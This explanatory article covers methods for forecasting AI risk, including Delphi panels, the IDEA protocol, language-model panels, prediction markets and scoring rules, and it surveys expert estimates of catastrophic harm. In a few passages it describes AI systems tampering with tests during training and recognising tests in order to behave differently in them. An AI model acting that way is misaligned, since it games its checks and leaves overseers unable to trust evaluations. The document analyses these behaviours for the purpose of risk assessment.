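# Matching forecasting methods to kinds of AI risk

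## What makes one AI risk harder to forecast than another?

Forecasting AI risk means estimating which harms AI might cause, how likely they are and when they might come. Governments, AI companies and research groups use these forecasts to decide which safeguards to build first. Most of the methods come from military planning, technology forecasting, the nuclear industry and betting markets. They work better for some AI risks than for others because the harms differ so much. Fraud committed with AI produces victims and bank losses within weeks, while a loss of human influence over the economy might take decades and might never reach a point when anyone could say it had happened.

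### Four kinds of risk

Misuse is harm that people cause by deliberately using AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) mentions a deepfake (a realistic fake video made with AI) that showed Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy surrendering.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. For example, a coding system rewarded in training for passing tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Grey and Segerie call this specification gaming, because the system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose.

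Structural harm builds up through many ordinary uses of AI and the incentives around them, with no single culprit or event. If AI makes it steadily cheaper to replace staff with software, thousands of firms can each make a sensible decision and together cause mass unemployment. Some writers fear a wider version, called gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy and politics.

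A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that comes much sooner or is much larger than the earlier trend implied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, includes a mild example from software. In a December 2025 test, the testing group METR estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human professional nearly five hours, which put it above the trend of earlier models. Experts also disagree about what to expect. In a 2025 survey that the report describes, experts estimated the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. One quarter of them gave 81% and another quarter only 30%, so the same result could look like a jump to one group and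 steady progress to the other.

Three of these four kinds derive from a short article, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, most writers on the subject divided AI risks into misuse and accidents, where an accident meant a system behaving in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both labels draw attention to the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the system or the system that failed, and miss what led up to it. Their example is the European railway network before 1914. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped to start a war that many of them saw as defensive. Neither label fits this case, because nobody misused the trains and they ran as designed. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

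Zwetsloot and Dafoe's AI example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. To tell when structure matters, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the risk would have fallen much if one person had behaved differently. If not, they say, it is more useful to ask what conditions made the harm likely than what triggered it.

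The boundaries between kinds of AI risk are loose. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Whittlestone and a co-author, insists that structure is a perspective on any risk, not a separate list of risks, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is "structural". The word "accident" is also disputed. In the discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (x-risk is existential risk), one side held that harm through negligence falls between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing. "Misalignment" is a narrower term than "accident" and avoids some of this confusion. A threefold scheme is still in official use. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the *International AI safety report 2026* lists malicious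 use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The loose boundaries affect forecasting because one analyst may file the Uber crash under accidents and another under structural harm, and they will then count different numbers of past cases.

A capability jump differs from the other kinds of risk because it is a way for risk to arrive and does no damage by itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as sources of risk, with the harm depending on who uses them, against what target and with what defences in the way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, likewise notes that dangerous capabilities can do harm through misuse, misalignment or failure. A jump shortens the time available to prepare, so defenders who expected to have three years before a new kind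 of cyberattack may get three months.

### Five methods, and what people want from them

In a Delphi panel, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The result is a summary of what the group believes after this exchange.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. In a forecasting tournament, people or AI systems state probabilities directly, and the organisers score their accuracy once the outcome is known.

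Scenario planners write several different, internally consistent futures and check a plan against each. They usually attach no probabilities.

In a wargame, people play opposing actors and make decisions as events unfold. The game produces a record of what they chose and why.

Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements and extends it forward. It needs a quantity that somebody has measured the same way for long enough.

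These methods serve different purposes. An insurer wants a probability. A ministry may care more about early warning, a sign that leaves time to act. Sarma and colleagues propose, as one such trigger, the moment when AI systems automate more than half of AI research. A safety team may worry most about a danger that nobody has listed. An official choosing between two policies wants to test a decision, and a probability alone is nearly useless for that. As Sarma and colleagues point out, knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening tells the official little about whether a given action would change that chance. Conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming another happens, are closer to what the official needs.

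Risk managers in other industries already separate these tasks. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) follows an international standard that distinguishes identifying risks, analysing their causes and likelihood, and evaluating whether they are acceptable. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work.) The paper places scenario analysis under identification and the Delphi technique under analysis. So it would be unfair to fault a set of scenarios for lacking probabilities, or a Delphi panel for missing a danger that its questionnaire left out.

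An early attempt to rank the methods did not make such distinctions. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues invited 32 experts to help set a research agenda. Fifteen took part, and twelve of them scored a list of methods from 1 to 5 on importance and on feasibility.

| Method | Mean importance | Mean feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical and judgemental methods combined | 4.52 | 3.78 |
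| Trend extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 |
| Delphi panel | 3.69 | 4.29 |
| Scenario analysis | 3.59 | 4.08 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 |
| Simulation and role-play games | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| Average of all listed methods | 3.64 | 3.88 |

Only five to nine experts scored each method, so a difference of a few tenths means little. The ratings are also opinions about how promising the methods were, given before most of them had any track record on AI. Their main limitation here is that the experts were judging how to forecast AI progress in general, and nobody asked them whether a method that suits benchmark scores would also suit terrorism or unemployment. The experts did see that something was missing, since they rated the question of how forecasts could help to identify and reduce risks 4.04 for importance and 2.88 for feasibility.

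Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 22 experts, find no consensus on which form of risk model suits which class of AI risk. A risk model lays out the steps from hazard to harm and attaches a probability or size to each.

### Six tests of whether a risk is forecastable

Hyndman's *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?* attributes predictability to how well people understand the causes, how much data they have, and whether the forecast can affect the outcome. *Why does forecasting fail?*, a textbook chapter on forecasting demand, adds whether the future resembles the past. These lists grew out of work on quantities such as electricity use, which meters measure directly and promptly. The outcomes of AI risks are harder to measure and slower to arrive, and some of the people and systems involved have reasons to mislead the forecaster. Six questions cover what makes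 one AI risk harder to forecast than another.

*Can anyone define and observe the outcome?* A forecast needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event has happened. Small differences in wording can change the forecast enormously. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between similar-sounding outcomes. Even for an outcome that sounds clearer, such as AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, the rules would have to specify whether a proof that mathematicians reach with AI's help counts. Companies' safety policies are often vaguer still. Jackson and colleagues cite the phrase "meaningful uplift", used of biological weapons, where uplift is how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it. The worry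 is real, but the phrase gives no number for deciding when a system's uplift has become meaningful.

*Are there comparable past cases?* Where there are, a forecaster can start from the base rate, which is how often such events have happened before. Grey and Segerie point to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Such cases are hard to count because, according to Jackson and colleagues, reports are selective and the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's part in an attack. Measuring AI's effect may become harder once most attackers use it routinely, because few attacks without AI will be left for comparison.

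Engineers can estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened by breaking it down into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining them. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, did this for a reactor catastrophe. The method works if engineers can list the ways the machine might fail, but no one has such a list for a general-purpose AI system in an open-ended setting.

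An AI risk is harder to forecast when feedback arrives too late to correct the forecaster. Good forecasters are calibrated, which means that about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance happens. They become calibrated by being wrong often and finding out soon. The forecast period, the time between making a forecast and judging it, can be a day for rain and decades for AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines, which found the experts' forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". A good record on short-term questions is somewhat reassuring, but nobody has shown that it carries over to long-term questions about unprecedented events.

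In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extrapolated the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe this as an exception among AI forecasts, most of which had far less specific targets. The prediction also depended on progress continuing as before, which it did in chess. For AI as a whole, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources relays three possibilities for the years to 2030: progress slows or levels off, continues at its present rate, or speeds up dramatically. Extrapolation is of limited help to a forecaster who must allow for all three.

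A risk is harder to forecast when the people involved, or the AI itself, adapt to being measured. Chess ratings stayed reliable because the only way to raise one was to win games, but many AI tests are easier to cheat on. Sarma and colleagues recount how Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking and released a different version. They also cite research in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, guessed missing answer options in a popular exam-style test 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions were in its training data. Criminals also change tactics once defenders learn the old ones. The worst case is an AI system that recognises a test and behaves differently in it. Participants raised this possibility at the workshop Jackson and colleagues describe. Passing a test would then be weak evidence of how the system behaves elsewhere.

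The last question is *does the forecast change the outcome?* Adaptation distorts the evidence that goes into a forecast, and publishing the forecast can also change what happens. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows along a steady curve, became a target when the semiconductor industry wrote it into its planning. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Warnings of harm tend to make the harm less likely. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a major attack and defenders fix the vulnerability in time, the forecast looks wrong when it is scored, and scorers can rarely tell whether such a warning prevented an attack or no attack was coming.

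### Existing, deployed, transforming

Two forecasts can also differ because they give dates for different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Capability begins when the first AI system can do something new, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment follows when the capability becomes part of widely used products or working routines. Transformation begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

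The gaps between the stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and very capable systems might help with their own adoption, so past delays may be a poor guide. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In 2024 wargames, the policies that players recommended varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

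The kinds of risk also arise at different stages. A misaligned system could do damage inside the company that made it, before any customer uses it. Misuse mostly happens after deployment, though someone could steal the system earlier. Structural harm arises largely in the third stage. Test scores track the first stage, so using their trend to forecast structural harm requires many assumptions about who adopts what and how fast.

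The table shows what to expect of each kind of risk, based on the six questions. These expectations come from first principles, and the record of actual forecasts may contradict them.

| Test | Capability jump | Misuse | Structural harm | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone define and observe the outcome? | Yes for a test score, less so for general ability | Mostly, though AI's part in an attack may stay hidden | Partly: unemployment is measurable, AI's share of it is disputed | Poorly: behaviour is visible, aims are not |
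| Are there comparable past cases? | Some, from earlier AI and other technologies | Many for fraud and hacking, few for mass-casualty attacks | Earlier technologies, with loose parallels | Small cases in training and testing, no catastrophe |
| Does feedback arrive in time? | Often within months | Yes for common crimes, too late for a catastrophe | After years or decades | Yes for minor failures, perhaps not for a major one |
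| Will the process go on as before? | No, by definition | Until attackers or defenders gain a new tool | Perhaps for years, unless adoption speeds up | Doubtful, as more capable systems may behave differently |
| Do actors or the AI adapt to measurement? | Developers train towards the tests | Attackers hide and change tactics | Firms and governments adjust, usually slowly | The system itself may recognise a test |
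| Does the forecast change the outcome? | Yes, by drawing in money and talent | Yes, by prompting defences | Yes, through policy, with long delays | Yes, if developers retrain or hold back a system |

Some of the widest differences are between risks in the same column. Ordinary fraud and an AI-assisted biological attack are both misuse, but most of the questions have favorable answers for fraud, while several have unfavorable answers for the attack. Rarity and size may matter as much as the kind of risk.

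The features that make a risk hard to forecast also affect some methods more than others. A prediction market needs resolution criteria to pay out, so it is of little use when people cannot agree on what happened. Scenario planning and wargames don't need such criteria, but they produce little that anyone could later score. Trend extrapolation works only if the underlying process continues. A Delphi panel can produce a number for almost any question, including questions on which none of its members has ever been able to check a forecast against an outcome.

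## What does a Delphi panel of AI experts tell us?

Delphi panels appeal to people who have to compare AI risks that share no unit of measurement, such as a bioweapon and a rise in unemployment. How far to trust a panel's numbers depends on how the organisers worded the questions and collected the answers, and on how often such panels have been right.

### How the method works

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and early 1960s, largely to forecast military technology. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) traces it to their dissatisfaction with meetings, where the loudest person could prevail over someone with a better argument, and people were reluctant to drop a stated opinion in front of their peers. A little-known RAND project of the time pooled the forecasts of horse-racing tipsters, which had the advantage that anyone could check them within 24 hours.

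Gordon illustrates the procedure with the date of the first crewed landing on Mars. In the first round, each expert privately names a year. In the second, the organisers share the range of answers and ask experts who gave a very early or very late year to reconsider and explain. One expert might expect a late landing because robots can do the same work. In the third round, everyone reads these reasons, without names attached, and may rebut them and revise their own answers. A fourth round repeats the exercise. Most panels have 15 to 35 members, and each round takes weeks.

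*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), by one of the procedure's inventors, reduces it to three features. The first is anonymity, which keeps a senior figure from dominating. The second is controlled feedback, in which members see a summary of the previous round instead of listening to one another, which cuts out digressions and point-scoring. The third is a statistical group answer, usually the median of the final answers, so every member's view counts and the panel can reach a result without anyone having to give in.

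Panellists learn from one another only through the facilitator, who therefore has a lot of influence. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of an online forecasting textbook, notes that a good facilitator can greatly improve a panel's chances of success.

### The IDEA protocol

Many risk analysts now use a shorter version of Delphi called the IDEA protocol, which Anca Hanea and colleagues set out in 2017. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The main difference from classical Delphi is that the experts talk to each other between two rounds of private answers.

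In the *investigate* step, each expert reads the background material and answers alone. For every quantity there are four questions:

1. What is the lowest value it could plausibly take?
2. What is the highest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The protocol makes experts think about both extremes before giving a best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to stick close to it and give too narrow a range.

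In the *discuss* step, the facilitator shows everyone's answers without names. The group then compares evidence and checks that everyone understands the question the same way, but nobody has to agree. In the *estimate* step, each expert privately answers the four questions again. In the *aggregate* step, the organisers combine these second answers, often by taking a plain average.

Suppose a health ministry wants to know how many of the country's hospitals ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) will shut down for at least a day next year. Four experts first guess 20, 25, 60 and 15. In the discussion, they learn that expert C, who said 60, had included small clinics. But C also knows from insurance data that many hospitals never announce an attack, and the others had counted only announced ones. C then lowers the estimate of 60, and the others raise theirs.

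| Expert | First best guess | Second best guess | Second range | Confidence in range | Range rescaled to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 | 15–45 | 80% | 15–45 |
| B | 25 | 30 | 20–40 | 50% | 14–46 |
| C | 60 | 35 | 20–60 | 80% | 20–60 |
| D | 15 | 22 | 11–33 | 80% | 11–33 |
| Mean | 30 | 28 | | | 15–46 |

The ranges need rescaling because B was only 50% confident. B's range extends 10 either side of the best guess, and multiplying by 80/50 widens that to 16. This rule of thumb assumes that a range grows in proportion to confidence. The panel's answer is then 28 hospitals, with an 80% range of 15 to 46.

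Between the rounds the mean fell from 30 to 28, but the median rose from 22.5 to 27.5, so whether discussion seems to have lowered or raised the estimate depends on which figure the organisers report. The gap between the highest and lowest best guess shrank from 45 to 13, partly because the experts had started to answer the same question.

### How accurate are Delphi panels?

In 1968 Dalkey tested the method on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, with questions whose answers he could look up, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Guesses at a single question often differed by a factor of 10,000. The students then saw the group's median and the range of the middle half of the guesses, and guessed again. The median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved away on 51 and did not change on 80, so 64% of the changes were improvements. In a separate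 test, groups using questionnaires did better than groups talking face to face on 13 of 20 questions, a margin that chance could explain.

Dalkey also worked out part of the reason for the improvement. Students who kept their first answer tended to be closer to the truth than students who changed theirs. When the students who changed moved towards the middle of the group, the average moved towards the answers of the better-informed. This works as long as the people who keep their answers know more, which is plausible for a question about telephones in Africa. When the question is the chance of an AI catastrophe, some people may keep their answers for other reasons.

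Most modern panels also circulate written reasons, which many organisers consider the most important part of the process. Dalkey tested this and found no gain in accuracy over circulating the numbers alone. But the experiment was small and asked students trivia questions, on which they had few facts to share. Experts with different specialities might well gain more from exchanging reasons.

Later studies mostly favour Delphi. Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviews the experiments. Delphi groups did better than a simple pooling of separate individual answers in twelve studies, worse in two, and tied in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured ways of running a group. A sales-forecasting experiment, *An examination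 of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989), had a similar result. Delphi and three other group techniques all improved on the average of the members' own biased forecasts. So a structured process seems to help, whether or not it is Delphi.

Counting Delphi's wins does not measure how much it improved accuracy. The laboratory groups also often differed from real expert panels in what their members knew and what feedback they received. The journal's *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that few validation studies exist and that these often don't report their conditions, which makes it hard to tell which parts of the procedure produce the accuracy.

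Few studies directly compare Delphi panels with prediction markets. A market responds to news immediately and rewards people for being right, while a Delphi panel records its members' reasoning.

Very little is known about how accurate Delphi panels are over decades. The first published Delphi study, which Gordon wrote with Olaf Helmer at RAND in 1964, asked 82 panellists, including the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, about breakthroughs up to the year 2000 and beyond. Gordon later counted oral contraceptives, organ transplants, automated translation and centralised data banks among the hits. The misses included controlled nuclear fusion, limited weather control, a crewed landing on Mars and a world population below 6 billion in 2000. But Gordon was informally reviewing his own study. He didn't score how close the predicted dates came, and nobody can check the panel's calibration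 without stated probabilities. Newer projects such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts about AI, should in time produce answers that can be scored.

### 272 experts on 24 AI risks

The largest Delphi study of AI risk is by Saeri and colleagues (June 2026). They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, each with at least two years' work on AI risk or three substantial publications. The panel answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November after seeing anonymous comments and charts of everyone's ratings. An AI system summarised some of the comments. Of those recruited, 214 completed all three rounds.

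Each expert rated only the risks that he or she claimed to know about, so 163 people covered opaque AI systems but only 34 covered environmental harm. For each risk the expert distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the five years to 2030. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, of which two are easy to show in numbers:

| Level | Deaths or injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
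| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion |

Some harms have no unit. A global collapse of democracy, for instance, also counts as catastrophic.

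The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for six of the risks. The 95% intervals show how far the average might shift with a different sample of experts, not how wrong the experts as a group might be.

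| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the three at the top of the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

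The list includes misuse, misalignment and, under several headings, structural harm. It does not include capability jumps. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems can do, such as deceive people or help design weapons, but not how suddenly they gain those abilities.

Saeri and colleagues attach several warnings to these alarming numbers. Most importantly, the percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The panellists specialise in AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, and each panellist rated the risks they had chosen to study.

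The estimates also depend on how the scale defines a catastrophe. The organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. That left a loss of $50 billion without a level of its own. The financial threshold is also not equivalent to the threshold of a million deaths. American regulators commonly value a life saved at more than $10 million, which would put a million deaths at over $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Two experts who both gave cyberattacks a 20% chance of catastrophe may have had different events in mind, one a very expensive year of hacking and the other mass death. In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%.

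The estimates also can't be added up to get the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens, and the panel never estimated that chance. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>). If the risks all tended to happen together, it could be close to the largest single estimate, 21.5%. The categories overlap too, since an AI-designed bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

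The drop between the scenarios is hard to interpret. The organisers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so one expert may have imagined mild reporting rules and another strict licensing. Estimates for the biggest risks fell furthest, perhaps because experts think those risks are easier to reduce, or only because higher estimates have more room to fall. The table is therefore not evidence that sensible policy would roughly halve the danger.

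### How wording moves expert answers

A 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which was a one-off questionnaire and not a Delphi panel, shows how far wording alone can shift an answer. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. The date for occupations was 69 years later.

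Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to deployment, because they think full automation of labour requires the economy to adopt the technology. But the questionnaire told respondents in both cases to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The most likely explanation is that respondents pictured whole jobs, with all their awkward parts, when they read "occupation", and something small and self-contained when they read "task".

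The answers were also unstable over time. In the year since the previous survey, the date for all tasks had moved 13 years closer and the date for all occupations 48 years closer. AI advanced quickly that year, but that can hardly explain a 48-year shift. Sarma and colleagues report that even with the definition held fixed, different ways of asking shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, for example asking for the year by which an event has a 50% chance or naming a year and asking for the probability.

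A Delphi panel offers some protection, because members' comments may reveal that they read a question differently, as in the hospital example. When Saeri and colleagues asked about the welfare of AI systems, one of their 24 risks, the comments showed that some experts were rating harm to the AI and others harm to people, so the organisers left those ratings out of their main charts. But if the wording biases everyone in the same direction, nobody's answer stands out and further rounds will not correct the bias.

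### Panels made of language models

A human panel is slow and expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested whether language models could replace the experts. One model was given five roles, such as malware analyst and threat-intelligence officer, and wrote an estimate with reasons in each. Another copy of the model, acting as facilitator, summarised the answers for the next round.

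One set of tests used hacking benchmarks, for which the true answers are known. The researchers hid one AI agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' results and asked it to estimate the hidden rate. Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the other agents' mean success rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers concealed the names of agents and benchmarks, the panels lost most of their skill, which suggests they had been drawing on real knowledge of the systems.

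This is good evidence that language models can estimate such quantities, but weaker evidence for the Delphi procedure, because these tests used only one round. Filling a gap among known results is also easier than forecasting. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, which is the situation a forecaster faces when capabilities jump.

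Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that used human experts. In one, two human panels estimated how likely an attacker with AI help was to develop working malware. GPT-5.1's panel came within 5.0 points of one human panel on average, and Claude's within 12.8, while the two human panels were 16.6 points apart. The models agreed less closely with the human experts in a study of sea-level rise. For 2050 under strong warming, both models estimated about 65 millimetres from melting ice sheets, compared with a human median of 120. For 2300, the two models' answers differed by a factor of 2.6.

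Another test revealed a wording problem. The briefing for a ransomware question listed the share of victims who pay (30%) and the amount they pay ($550,000). Four of the five roles in each panel started from the product of the two, although the question was only about the amount. After the researchers reworded the question and reran it, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median. Being able to rerun a panel so easily is an advantage of the method, since repeating a human panel because of one ambiguous line would rarely be worth the effort.

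However, one model playing five roles is not equivalent to five experts. Different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round and by only 0.5 after feedback. The same role played by different models still differed by 4.4 points. The consensus of a single-model panel is therefore a poor guide to the uncertainty, and Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at first-round spread and disagreement between models instead.

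### What a panel is good for

A panel is most clearly useful for ranking risks of very different kinds. Saeri and colleagues' panel put unemployment, cyberattacks and misalignment on one scale, which no market price or trend line does. The ranking is coarse, though. The top five risks had average severities between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means almost nothing. The ranking also depends on the question. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all 272 experts picked the three risks that worried them most, but its severity ranked twentieth when rated by the people who claimed expertise in it. A government could reasonably use such a list to decide which dozen risks to study first, but it should not divide a budget in proportion to the percentages.

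Panels are also good at showing where experts disagree, and why. In comments on misalignment, some experts predicted that by 2030 AI systems could carry out sustained attacks on infrastructure by themselves. Others held that AI has no goals of its own and only reflects human values. A reader who sees only the average of about 17% cannot tell whether most experts said something near 17% or a minority said something near certainty. No amount of data would settle some disagreements, such as whether companies that supply computing power should answer for what others do with it. That is a question of values, and Saeri and colleagues treat it as one.

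Agreement among panelists is weaker evidence of accuracy after they have seen each other's answers. In Dalkey's first rounds, before any feedback, groups that agreed closely tended to be more accurate. After feedback, the answers converged much faster than they improved, and Dalkey concluded that there had been "too much convergence". The students changed their answers mainly because they were far from the median and only slightly because they were far from the truth. The spread of a panel's first-round answers is therefore a better measure of its uncertainty than the spread in its final round.

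Gordon warns that a panel's result represents that group's opinion and does not predict what a different panel would say, and the two malware panels support his warning. For a risk such as misalignment, with no past catastrophes to learn from, experts who have read the same papers and talked to the same colleagues may agree closely and all be wrong.

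## Can markets and tournaments put a probability on an AI catastrophe?

Prediction markets and forecasting tournaments reward accuracy with money or prestige, which gives people a reason to study a question closely and say what they really think. Members of a Delphi panel, by contrast, lose nothing if they are wrong. But someone eventually has to settle a market or tournament question, and for an AI catastrophe that could take decades or be impossible.

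### How a price becomes a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a bill becomes law by the end of the month and nothing if it doesn't, and it trades at $0.30. A trader who gives the bill a 40% chance expects to get back $0.40 per contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who gives it a 20% chance sells, which pushes the price down. Trading slows when nobody with money to spare thinks the price is wrong enough to be worth correcting. The price is then a rough average of the traders' beliefs, with more weight on those who stake more. Fees make it imprecise by a cent or two. A rich trader with a bad theory can distort it for a while, but others can profit by trading against him.

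### How scoring rules reward honesty

In tournaments, forecasters earn a score instead of a profit. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Say a forecaster believes the bill has a 30% chance of passing. If she reports 30%, she scores 0.49 if it passes (0.7²) and 0.09 if it fails (0.3²), so she expects a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting either 50% or 10% would worsen her expected score to 0.25. In general, someone who believes *p* and reports *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The second term penalizes misreporting and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

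The same formula barely penalizes large overestimates of very small risks. If an event has a true chance of one in a million and a forecaster says 1%, the forecaster has overstated the risk ten-thousandfold, but the expected penalty is only about 0.01², or 0.0001. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is more sensitive at the extremes and gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens.

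### Why the incentives weaken for distant catastrophes

At 4% interest, $1 paid at the end of 2050 is worth about $0.39 today. This difference matters a great deal in a market that pays no interest on traders' money.

Suppose a trader thinks an AI catastrophe by 2050 has a 5% chance. A "Yes" contract pays $1 at the end of 2050 if the catastrophe has happened, and a "No" contract pays $1 if it hasn't. If $1 paid then is worth $0.39 today, Yes is worth 5% of $0.39 to him, or about $0.02, and No is worth 95% of it, or about $0.37. One Yes and one No together always pay $1, so their prices add up to about $1, and No costs $0.37 only when Yes costs $0.63. At any Yes price between $0.02 and $0.63, he does better to leave his money in the bank, so he would have no reason to correct a market that showed 10% or 50%.

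An exchange can fix most of this by paying interest on deposits. Traders can also sell before 2050, but then they are partly betting on what later traders will pay.

Interest doesn't fix markets on human extinction, because a Yes contract pays out only when nobody is left to collect. The contract is worthless even to a buyer who thinks extinction is certain. Tournaments have the same flaw, because organisers can score an extinction question only if extinction did not happen, in which case the winning answer is 0%. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, survivors could in principle collect, as long as the exchange, the courts and the currency had also survived.

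Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for an outcome by scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's answers, which are available within weeks. If forecasters expect the others to work hard and get close to the truth, the best way to predict those answers is to look for the truth themselves. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept that the method did as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies.

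Critics doubt that scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's answers works for AI catastrophe. The method assumes that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what the others will say. But a forecaster who privately believes 10%, and expects everyone else to say 1%, scores best by writing 1%. Once a tournament publishes its medians, forecasters in the next one can start from those and adjust slightly. Their answers may then converge without any new evidence.

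### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used reciprocal scoring for the long-term questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked first alone and then in teams, and explained their forecasts in writing. The organisers gave prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

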